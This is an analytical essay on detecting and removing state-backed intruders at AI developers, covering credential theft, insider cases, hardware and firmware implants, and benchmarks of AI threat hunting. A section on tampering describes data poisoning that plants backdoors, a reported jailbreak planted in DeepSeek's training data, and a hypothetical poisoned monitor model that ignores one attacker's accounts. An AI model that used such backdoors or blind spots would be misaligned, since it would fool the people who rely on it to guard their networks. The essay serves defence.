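In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to China, read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. It got access by forging tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

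Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. At the time it replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after one replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for old keys, so this one still worked more than two years past its planned retirement date.

The case also involved a software flaw. The key should have opened only personal accounts, such as Hotmail, but a mistake in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open government and company mailboxes too. A strong model might have found that mistake, and fixing it would have kept these forged tokens out of the State Department. But the group could still have opened personal accounts for as long as Microsoft trusted the key.

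Microsoft never established how the group got the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer, and were still investigating nine months later. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation, that the key had ended up in a file saved when a computer crashed. Microsoft soon realised it had found no such file, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. The Board also noted that the group might have taken other keys.

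Microsoft's main suspicion is that the key theft is linked to an earlier intrusion by the same group, Storm-0558. In 2020 Microsoft bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and gave one of the engineers there a Microsoft login. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised his device. In 2021 the group captured a session token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as him. No direct evidence connects this intrusion with the stolen key, but it suggests that buying a company can give intruders already inside it a way into the buyer's network. AI developers that buy start-ups run the same risk.

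The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when an unusual application read a mailbox. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the next day. The Commerce Department did not have the licence. Microsoft turned on the department's detailed log after the discovery, but had collected no entries for the earlier weeks.

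When Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, the group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the cancellation had worked. The cancellation also gave Microsoft an unusually reliable way to detect the intruders, because no legitimate system still used the key and any further attempt to sign a token with it had to come from them.

### SolarWinds after the malicious update

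The SolarWinds intruders forged tokens three years earlier, using keys they took from their victims. The malicious update let them into an organisation's network. At some victims they then gained administrator rights and copied the key that the organisation's own login server used to sign tokens for cloud services such as Microsoft 365. From then on they could impersonate any user and read that user's cloud email from their own computers.

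In December 2020 FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy disabled the backdoor in the SolarWinds update by taking control of an internet address it contacted. FireEye warned that this would not remove the intruders from networks where they had set up other ways in. Even if a victim deleted the SolarWinds software, rebuilt the server it had run on and reset every employee's password, the intruders could still open its mail with a forged token until the victim replaced its signing key.

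Administrators who suspected that the key had been stolen had to replace it twice in quick succession. Microsoft's login server normally keeps accepting the previous key for a while after a change, so that nobody gets locked out, and only the second replacement made it reject the stolen one.

### Replacing every secret at an AI developer

A developer that suspects a thief has copied many of its credentials needs to replace all of them, which requires a list. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend an inventory of keys that gives each one's type and purpose, where it is stored and used, and when it should expire. Such a list is hard to keep complete in a research company. Researchers start experiments on rented clusters, and each experiment needs secrets to reach the data, the code and the storage for its results. People in a hurry paste these secrets into notebooks or chat messages. If an engineer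 later deletes a secret from code, the version history still contains it.

Even small gaps in a developer's inventory of secrets can leave an intruder with a working credential. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 2,000 secrets and its inventory lists 99% of them, so 20 are missing. An intruder has copied 100 of the 2,000 at random. The chance that he didn't copy a given unlisted secret is 95%, so the chance that he copied none of the 20 is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the developer replaced every secret on the list, he would still have about a 64% chance of holding a working credential.

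The developer also has to replace secrets in the right order, because some give access to others. Someone with a signing key can produce tokens for every service, and someone with an administrator's account on the vault (the server where a company stores its secrets) can read everything in it. The developer has to replace these first. Otherwise, anyone who still holds one can collect the replacements for the rest.

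Replacing secrets will break services. A forgotten program, for example, may stop working because its old secret no longer opens the database, and the person who wrote it may have left. For planned changes, Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise a period in which services accept both the old key and the new one. A developer trying to shut out a thief can't do this, because the thief could use the old key throughout. The developer has to choose between an outage and a delay. A company can easily choose the delay, as Microsoft did when it stopped replacing its consumer keys after an outage. For an AI developer, an outage could interrupt a training run that has occupied thousands of chips for weeks.

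Restoring a server from a backup can make a cancelled secret usable again. A secret that the developer has properly cancelled is harmless even if an old copy survives, but engineers who restore a backup may also restore the old list of trusted keys, with the stolen one on it. The draft guidance therefore tells agencies to destroy retired private keys everywhere, including in backups and archives.

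### Replacing secrets while the intruder watches

Suppose an intruder has stolen the secret that a company's nightly backup program uses, and that this secret gives read access to the vault. On Monday the engineers replace the password for the code repository and put the new one in the vault. On Tuesday they do the same with the key to the training cluster. On Wednesday they replace the backup program's secret.

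The defenders have now replaced every secret on their list. But the intruder read the vault on Tuesday night, so he has the new repository password and the new cluster key. He has lost only the backup program's secret, which he no longer needs.

Something like this may have happened at Trivy, where the March break-in was the attacker's second. The team had disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but over a few days instead of all at once. According to OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets as the team created them. *Trivy supply chain attack*, from Trivy's developer Aqua Security, gives the simpler explanation that the team missed some stolen credentials, which stayed valid. Either way, the attacker came back on 19 March and altered 76 of the 77 published versions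 of a companion tool, so people who requested an old, trusted version received malware that stole their credentials. The team contained this second attack in about three hours.

Docker advises revoking all credentials at once and only then issuing new ones. No old credential still works when the new ones are issued, but everything that depends on them stops in the meantime. If the intruder has a program running on the vault itself, he will still see the new secrets arrive. The defenders therefore have to remove him from the machines that create and store secrets before they create any, which makes replacing credentials only one step in evicting him.

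### An engineer at Google

A state that recruits an employee, or gets its own candidate hired, gains valid access without having to steal a password. The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, who worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024) alleges that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied text from confidential files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. It alleges that he took more than 500 files this way.

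At the time, Google logged certain transfers out of its network and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the earlier files. He was in China that week, and Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that a colleague scanned Ding's badge in the American office on three days, including the day he signed.

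Google apparently learned the rest only on 29 December, when it heard that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Its staff then searched his network history and found the uploads, about 19 months after the first one. Google had kept the logs and could have searched them earlier, but nobody had a reason to. A model that reviewed an employee's whole history after one suspicious upload might well have found the other 500 files three weeks sooner. But most of what he took had left the company months before that upload.

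In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade-secret counts stood. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

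On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has put sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case is worrying mainly because it shows that one man could take designs for chips and data-centre software without much skill or, as far as a court has found, any help from a state. He took no model weights, and the case does not so far prove that China placed or directed a spy at Google.

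### Workers under false names

North Korea instead gets its own people hired for remote IT jobs. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026), these workers rely on AI-enhanced personas and American front companies. Their wages help pay for the country's weapons programmes. In many of these schemes, an accomplice in the United States receives the employer's laptop and keeps it running at home. The worker controls it from abroad but appears to log in from an American address.

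Such a worker passes every technical check, because the company issued the laptop and the password. Money appears to be the main purpose, and most of these workers may never go near anything secret. But a state that wanted model weights could use the same method.

Dismissing such a worker does not necessarily end his access, because he may have created machine secrets or additional accounts during ordinary work. The employer also has to find those. Meeting new staff in person and handing them a physical security key would probably stop more of these workers than any software could.

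Monitoring can reveal that an employee did something unusual, such as uploading files to a private account or logging in from one country while his badge is in use in another, but it is much worse at showing why. Ding's job entitled him to read many of the files he took, and his explanation for the upload that Google caught was conceivable. If a recruited employee opens only the documents his work requires, and does so at normal hours, the software has nothing unusual to flag.

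Some of what a recruited insider learns never passes through a monitored machine, and administrators cannot revoke what he remembers after he is dismissed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that valuable research ideas can leave a company through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and they recommend restricting who has access to complete ideas. Model weights are easier to protect in this respect because nobody can memorise them.

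### Where AI helps

Premise 3 was that finding and removing an intruder depends on things a better model does not provide. This is only partly true for credentials, because much of the work is reading large amounts of messy text, which models do well.

A developer can use AI models to look for exposed secrets. Ordinary scanning software recognises keys by their format. A model can also interpret a message such as "same password as the old cluster, but with a 7", and can read years of code history and chat that no one would otherwise check. It cannot tell whether an intruder has already copied a secret it finds, but the developer can replace the secret either way.

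Models can also work out what each account can reach. Suppose an intern can edit a script that deletes old files, and the script runs every night under an account that can read the storage holding the model weights. Nobody gave the intern access to the weights, but he can reach them by changing the script, and so can anyone who steals his password. Existing tools trace such paths where a company records its permissions in a standard form. A model could also trace them through scripts and configuration files outside that record. Closing these paths limits what a thief can reach with a stolen credential, even if the developer hasn't identified the thief. The developer can also use a map of the paths to decide which secrets to replace first.

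The third use is to spot odd behaviour by valid accounts. The State Department did this with a hand-written rule and staff willing to follow up an ambiguous alert. A model could write many more such rules and investigate every alert they produced. But spotting odd behaviour depends on knowing what is normal, and the State Department's staff knew which applications normally read their mailboxes. If an intruder has used an administrator's account every few weeks for two years, and a new model learns what is normal from the logs of that period, his visits are part of what it learns as normal.

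## Implants in firmware, hardware and training pipelines

An administrator can list and read user accounts, router settings and stored passwords. But an intruder can also leave an *implant*, which is hidden code or circuitry that gives later access. The hardest implants to find are in hardware or in *firmware*, the software that manufacturers store inside devices to make them work. According to premise 3, removing an intruder can depend on being able to inspect the hardware, and few owners can inspect a chip.

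### Below the operating system

When a server starts, the first program to run is the boot firmware, a small program on the circuit board. It loads the operating system, such as Windows or Linux, from the drive. The drive and the network card each have their own processor and firmware. Most servers also contain a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors. Harris and Harris point out that the BMC keeps running when the main server is off.

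Reinstalling the operating system replaces files on the drive and changes nothing in these lower layers.

| Where the implant is | What that layer does | What usually removes the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Starts the machine and loads the operating system | Rewriting the firmware from a trusted copy |
| Management controller | Monitors and restarts the server | Rewriting its firmware or replacing the board |
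| Device firmware | Runs a drive, network card or similar part | Replacing the device |
| Chip or circuit board | Carries out the instructions of everything above | Replacing the part |

Code in a lower layer can also hide from the software above it, because that software accesses the machine only through the lower layer. Even a virus scanner that works correctly, for example, can read a disk only through the drive's firmware. An implant in that firmware can return a clean copy of a block when the scanner reads it, then a malicious one when the machine next starts.

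### Drives and intercepted parcels

In February 2015 the Moscow security company Kaspersky (2015) described a group of hackers, which it named the Equation Group, whose tools rewrote the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard drive. The new firmware survived formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it kept a hidden area on the disk for storing stolen information. Most drives have a function for writing firmware but none for reading it back, which left investigators "practically blind", according to Kaspersky's Costin Raiu. Kaspersky learned of the technique because it recovered the two software modules that did the rewriting.

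Many people believe a state sponsored the Equation Group, and they usually suspect the NSA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*. Kaspersky's *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* says the group probably infected hard drive firmware only a few times, and advises anyone who suspects a drive to buy a new one. That is sensible for one drive but expensive for a data centre with many thousands.

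The NSA's tampering with shipments is better documented, because the agency described it in an internal newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). Staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants, repacked them and sent them on. The newsletter called such operations "some of the most productive" of the unit that ran them. One beacon made contact only after several months, and the agency then used it to explore the target's network. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) reported that the document was published that May, along with a photograph of a team opening a Cisco router.

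Even complete logs can fail to reveal an implant of this kind. The owner of an intercepted router could keep every record from the day it arrived and still find no break-in, because the tampering happened before the router's first log entry.

### The Cisco firewalls

The best recent case is a campaign against Cisco firewalls, in which a state-sponsored group kept its access through restarts and updates. Cisco (2025) says government agencies asked it for help in May 2025. The intruders had used flaws unknown at the time, and *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), found their malware on versions of the firewall software that were then fully patched.

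The intruders rewrote the boot program on some older firewalls. Each time the firewall started, the altered program changed the next program in memory, which then changed the operating system's core. The changed core then modified the part of the firewall that handles remote logins. When a login request arrived with a secret value unique to that victim, the firewall ran whatever code came with it. That code could record administrators' commands and let the intruders' devices in without a password. An earlier version had switched logging off completely, but the new one suppressed only selected messages.

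These firewalls dated from 2012 and lacked *Secure Boot*, which blocks start-up code without the manufacturer's valid signature. Cisco had seen no such tampering on models with Secure Boot. In this case a patch did remove the foothold, because Cisco's September 2025 update also looked for the altered boot program and deleted it.

In April 2026, however, American and British agencies disclosed a second implant, Firestarter, on newer Cisco firewalls in ranges that Cisco had listed as having Secure Boot. The intruders had installed it before their victims patched. CISA (2026) warned that the intruders could return after patching without exploiting the original flaws again.

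Cisco Talos, the company's research arm, explained how Firestarter survived. When the firewall begins an orderly restart, the implant saves a copy of itself under the name of a log file and adds itself to the list of programs that run at start-up. Once running again, it restores the original list and deletes the traces. This does not alter the boot firmware, which is probably why Secure Boot did not stop it.

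Pulling out the firewall's power cord removes the implant, because the implant saves itself during an orderly shutdown. But sudden power loss can corrupt the disk, so Cisco recommends wiping and reinstalling the device, then replacing every password, certificate and key on it.

CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that one American federal agency installed the September patches, but the Firestarter malware stayed on its firewalls, and in March 2026 the intruders used it to reinstall their other malware. CISA discovered the intruders when its network monitoring picked up suspicious connections, so the evidence came from outside the infected firewalls. It then ordered federal agencies to send in snapshots of their firewalls' memory. Neither CISA nor Cisco named a state, although Censys had earlier found evidence that pointed to China.

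Other manufacturers have had the same problem. The Stack reports that hackers in a 2022-2023 campaign got into more than 20,000 Fortinet devices and used malware that also survived restarts and firmware upgrades.

### The disputed Supermicro story

The most famous report of implanted hardware remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had fitted grain-sized spy chips to server boards made by the Californian company Supermicro and used them to infiltrate Apple and Amazon. Supermicro (2018) replied that it had never found such a chip or heard of one from a customer. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused the story with an infected driver found on a single server in 2016, and Amazon said it had never found modified hardware in the boards. ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* reported that American and British security agencies saw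 no reason to doubt the companies. That December, Supermicro said an audit had found nothing malicious, according to *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018).

In February 2021, Bloomberg alleged in a new story that the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips (summarised by Data Center Dynamics). Supermicro (2021) denied this too, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, noted that Bloomberg had never retracted its first story, but that the new one relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and that no spy chip had turned up in public.

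The Supermicro story is not good evidence that China tampered with server hardware. Supermicro would have denied the story whether or not it was true, because it had servers to sell. Apple and Amazon also denied it, and their denials count for more because both could have blamed a supplier. No one has publicly produced an altered board, which would have settled the matter. The NSA's interception of parcels does show that tampering with hardware in transit is practical.

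### What goes into an AI data centre

Many parts in AI data centres could hold an implant, and a good share of them come from China. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) lists Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, liquid cooling and optical transceivers, the plugs that turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables. Power and cooling controls come from a few vendors whose supply chains are hard to trace. Techstrong IT puts China's share of American imports at more than 40% for batteries and near 30% for some types of transformer and switchgear.

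The risk to model weights depends on which parts are compromised. A doctored electrical transformer could shut down a data centre, but no weights pass through it. Much of the concern about Chinese electrical equipment is therefore about sabotage. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, for instance, relies on Gladstone's warning that Chinese-made components in transformer substations could serve as back doors for sabotage. Theft would more likely involve parts that handle data or control servers, such as transceivers, drives, network cards and management controllers.

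Harris and Harris worry most about the baseboard management controllers (BMCs). They write that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's BMC chips, which are in every Nvidia DGX server. They expect China to be targeting ASPEED already, but offer no public evidence that it has succeeded. They also report a former intelligence official's view that the only guaranteed defence is to control the supply chain from the mine to final assembly. No AI developer could do that, but a developer could still make tampering harder through smaller measures, such as buying some servers through channels that hide the customer's identity.

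Suppliers can also keep access after delivery. An owner may give the maker of a cooling system a remote connection for monitoring pumps and installing updates. A state that controls or has hacked the supplier could use that connection without any implant. If the cooling computer shares a network with the servers' management controllers, an intruder with a pump technician's password could reach those controllers. The owner can put the two on separate networks and turn on the remote connection only when a repair requires it.

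As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported finding an implant in the hardware of an AI cluster. The Daily Beast relays a July 2025 remark by Anthropic that people have "periodically" found backdoors in Chinese products in the AI supply chain, though the remark doesn't describe a specific case. But few owners look for implants, and the American Security Project notes that no general rule obliges them to report physical intrusions. However, China has a reason to use such implants sparingly, because its manufacturers could lose a very large market if one were confirmed.

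The American government has started to act on the supply of parts. OECD's *Trump Administration Plans Ban on Chinese Data Center Components* (2026) reported in August that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese-made transceivers. As with the Chinese carriers' licences, a ban on new parts would not remove those already in place. Replacing hardware can also be slow, and Techstrong IT reports waits of up to five years for large transformers.

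### Measured boot and remote attestation

Two techniques can give an owner evidence of what a machine ran when it started. *Measured boot* records a fingerprint of each program before it runs, and *remote attestation* sends the record to another computer for checking.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from a file in such a way that changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. A security chip on the circuit board holds a running total, R, which starts at zero. For each program P, the chip calculates

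R_new = H(R_old, H(P))

where H is the hash function. Software can add to R in this way, but it cannot set R to a value of its choice or undo an earlier step without restarting the machine. The whole process goes like this:

1. A piece of code that nobody can rewrite runs first. It hashes the boot firmware and adds the result to R.
2. The boot firmware runs, hashes the program that loads the operating system, and adds that result to R. Each program does the same for the next.
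3. A checking server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The security chip signs R and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The checking server verifies the signature and compares R with the value that a clean machine would produce. If the two differ, it can refuse to give the machine any passwords or model weights.

The random number stops an intruder from resending an old, clean answer. If an intruder has altered the boot firmware, step 1 records the altered version before it runs, and the intruder's code cannot erase that entry later.

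The comparison shows only that the firmware is the version the manufacturer released. If someone at the factory added malicious code to that version, the "clean" value already reflects it. An extra chip that reads the signals on a wire may not run any of the measured programs, in which case R stays the same.

An attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key can sign malicious firmware, and Secure Boot will accept it. Measured boot will still record an unfamiliar hash, but the firmware will get through if the owner approves anything with the manufacturer's signature. Owners may be tempted to do this because maintaining a list of exact hashes for every part and version takes a lot of work.

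Attestation also misses what happens after start-up. Firestarter inserted its code into a program that was already running, so a record of the boot firmware would probably have looked normal.

### What a model can read

When Kaspersky published its findings, Threatpost reported that checking a drive meant taking it out of the computer and having an expert copy its firmware. Even then, very few people could have recognised the malicious code. A strong AI model could largely make up for that lack of expertise. Firmware is code, and a model that can find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD should be able to read much of it. It could compare thousands of copies and explain every difference.

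Cisco set up a full-time team that analysed recorded traffic and firmware from the infected devices. A model could probably have shortened that work. As with BRICKSTORM, the malware differed from victim to victim, so the NCSC published no file fingerprints. A model can look for code that does the same thing even when no two copies match. Cisco's simple test for Firestarter looked for a process with a certain name, but the name could change, and a legitimate process with the same name sometimes got stuck and caused false alarms.

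Checking firmware for implants with an AI model requires a true copy of the firmware. An infected drive can return a clean version instead, and even a better model would correctly classify that version as clean. To get a true copy, somebody has to read the memory chip directly, with equipment that bypasses the drive's own processor.

Tampering inside a chip is even harder to detect. An inspector can grind the chip away layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. AI is well suited to this comparison, but it needs the photographs and a trustworthy design. The inspection also destroys the chip, so an owner can inspect only a sample.

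Inspecting a sample of servers works well against large-scale tampering but can easily miss a few chosen machines, however well the model analyses the pictures. Suppose a cluster has 12,500 servers and a state has tampered with ten of them. If the owner dismantles 250 servers, or 2%, the chance of finding at least one of the ten in the sample is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To raise that chance to 90%, the owner would have to dismantle, and so destroy, about 2,600 servers. If a factory had tampered with half of all the boards, a sample of ten would almost certainly include one.

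### Tampering with the model itself

An intruder can also tamper with the AI model a developer relies on for defence. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but a subverted model can behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

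Someone inside the developer's network could edit the training code, add examples to the training data or alter the finished weights. An outsider can also add to the data by publishing text that the developer later collects. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main danger.

In a reported incident from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get past the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the account of the incident. If it is accurate, one person working alone subverted a leading model without needing to break into DeepSeek.

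The other main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models did not need more. The largest was still small by frontier standards, so saying that 250 documents would be enough for any model is an extrapolation. But if the number stays near 250, checking samples of the data will not help much. A random sample of one million documents from a hypothetical collection of a billion would have only about a 22% chance of including any of the 250.

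Banerjee and Aarne also describe models with secret loyalties, which would serve an attacker's interests in many kinds of situations without any trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the abilities this requires but might gain them soon.

Even a simple backdoor could make a model unreliable at detecting intruders. Suppose a developer uses its newest model to review every sign-in, and an intruder has poisoned the training data so that the model treats any account with "lab7" in its name as harmless. The model catches other intruders and passes its tests, so staff trust it more. If engineers then train the next model partly on this one's judgements, the next model may have the same blind spot. The example is hypothetical, and neither the DeepSeek incident nor the experiment involved a model guarding a network.

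A developer can reduce the risk by having a second model review some of the same records. This could be another company's model or one the developer trained before any suspected break-in. If the two models disagree about an account, a person can investigate. The check is weaker if both companies collected the same poisoned web pages, and a developer that uses an older model gives up part of its capability lead.

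## How well AI finds an intruder who is already inside

A supporter of the capability lead has a good reply to premise 3: a developer can set its best model to hunt for intruders. Whether the model finds any depends a lot on what the developer asks it to do. The technician at the accounting firm, for example, might ask which account the nightly program used, or whether an alarm about the printer's account deserves his attention. Or he might have no alarm or suspicion and ask whether an intruder is in the network.

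Researchers have tested AI models on answering questions about a known incident, sorting alerts, and threat hunting. Recent models are very good at answering the questions but much worse at threat hunting, the job that matters most when an intruder has stayed hidden.

### Questions about a known incident

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models 31 questions from a public competition for security analysts. The questions concern two attacks on a fictional company, one that defaced its website and one that encrypted its files for ransom. The models could search the company's logs and look up suspicious addresses. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in a run that cost about $29. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%, Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 earned 87.1%. Differences of a few points mean little, because GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4%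 in one run and 78.8% in another, and the researchers could not isolate the reason.

Extra money tended to help less in defence than in attack. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per defensive question increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On a set of hacking challenges, raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge improved the same model's score by about ten points and Opus 4.8's by nearly 19. GPT-5.5 was an exception, gaining more from extra money in defence than in attack.

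Feedback probably explains part of the difference. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* points out that an attacker learns at once when an exploit works, while a defender gets no such signal. An attacking model can therefore keep trying until something succeeds. In the defensive test, Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending often went on more searches after the model had already missed the crucial field in the logs.

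In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), an earlier and broadly similar test, models investigate attacks on a Microsoft cloud network by searching its security logs.

Even a known attack can be hard to interpret. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 216 small sets of log records, all from attacks, with related entries already matched up by the researchers. The models had to judge whether each set showed preparation, execution or a visible result, or had too little evidence to tell. The best model was right 44% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Competition questions do not test whether a model recognises that there is too little evidence, because they have definite answers.

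### Hunting without a lead

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) reports the worst results. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records that included a staged attack. Without questions or hints to guide it, the model had to find every malicious event and report its exact time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run.

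The researchers' pass mark was to find 50% of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Opus 4.6 reached 50% in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did not reach it in any.

Kumar is the chief executive of the security company Simbian, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Simbian sells AI agents for threat hunting, so it gains if general-purpose models look inadequate on their own. The models it tested are also several releases old. But the task is much closer to a real hunt than a set of questions, and the same weakness appeared in a milder form in a later test without clues.

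In *CyberClear*, Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, to reconstruct attacks from logs. The best systems scored 0.89 out of 1 for describing single steps correctly, but only 0.65 for getting the order and causes of a longer attack right. Scores fell as the number of log files grew. These results look far better than 3.8%, partly because the grading gave credit for the general sense of an account. All 450 cases contained an attack, so the test did not measure whether a model could recognize a clean network.

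Anthropic could use Mythos 5.2 on its own network, and OpenAI could use Astra on its own. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result on how well either model finds intruders without hints.

### Why the scores are so far apart

A guided investigation gives a model a lot of help. In the test by Kassianik and colleagues, each wrong answer revealed a hint and lowered the score. For 23 of the 31 questions, the model also received the answers to earlier ones. The questions help too, because asking which address attacked the website tells the model that there was an attack and roughly where to look.

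Models may also have learned the answers in training, because Splunk, which makes the log-search software, published the competition data in 2017. The researchers checked this by testing the models without the logs or any other tools.

| Model | With logs and tools | Question alone | Question and earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% | 77.2% |
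| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

Opus 4.8 could earn half the points without opening a log, which makes its 93.9% much less impressive. Fable 5 could earn few points that way but still scored 88.4% with the logs, so memory cannot explain most of the gap between the two kinds of test.

The scoring exaggerates the gap as well. Competitors give one answer at a time, while Chona and colleagues counted every malicious event. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 malicious events, and 950 of them come from a program that guesses passwords. A model that reports one of the guesses and 30 of the other 50 events has found most of what an analyst would want to know, but it scores 3.1%. Something similar seems to have happened in the real test. Black Hat MEA reports that, in Simbian's results, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events but had a coverage score of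 0.46 out of 1, which MSSP Alert describes as 46% success.

A defender can discover an intruder by detecting a single malicious event. If a model flags each malicious event with a probability of 3.8%, independently of the others, it will flag at least one of 100 events about 98% of the time. If the intruder leaves only four events, the chance falls to 14%. A low detection rate per event is therefore a bigger problem against quiet intruders. Even after detecting one event, a defender who wants to remove the intruder completely still has to find every foothold.

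### Looking for footholds

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested that search more directly. One task in its benchmark, AuditBench, was to read a few seconds or minutes of a computer's logs, find the moment when an intruder set up a way to return, and name the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five footholds in the raw logs of the researchers' own machines, with no false alarms.

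The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on data from a large exercise by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It found all four footholds but also raised 34 false alarms. GPT-5 raised only three but missed one foothold. Together, the logs covered about eight minutes of activity on single computers. At the same rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise about 6,000 false alarms per computer per day, and GPT-5 about 540. Both models are now old, and this extrapolation is rough. It is also slightly harsh, because the researchers chose some of the harmless logs for having already fooled another detector.

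Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten hacked cloud servers. An ordinary security product had raised alarms about 30% to 40% of what the attackers did on each server. The rest had left only silent changes on the disk. The models followed up the alarms well, but they rarely searched the whole disk for anything else. On average they earned 58.8% of the available marks for detecting ways to return, such as scheduled tasks and added accounts. The best, Qwen3.7 Max, earned 79.0%. (Alibaba makes Qwen and employs most of the researchers, though models from three other companies did the marking.)

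An ordinary disk scanner scored 2.1% on the same measure, because it looks for known malware, not scheduled tasks. Even a mediocre model was therefore much better than what many companies use today. But eight of the ten staged attacks hijacked the server's computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency. This is easy to notice, so a state that wants to stay hidden for years has no reason to do it.

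### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a developer's network records 10 million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. The developer's detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.01% of harmless ones. Each day it would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

If p is the share of events that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector recognises, and f the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, then

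P(real | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

In the example, about 1% of the alarms are real. Raising d from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless events. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in a million, a hundredth of its value in the example.

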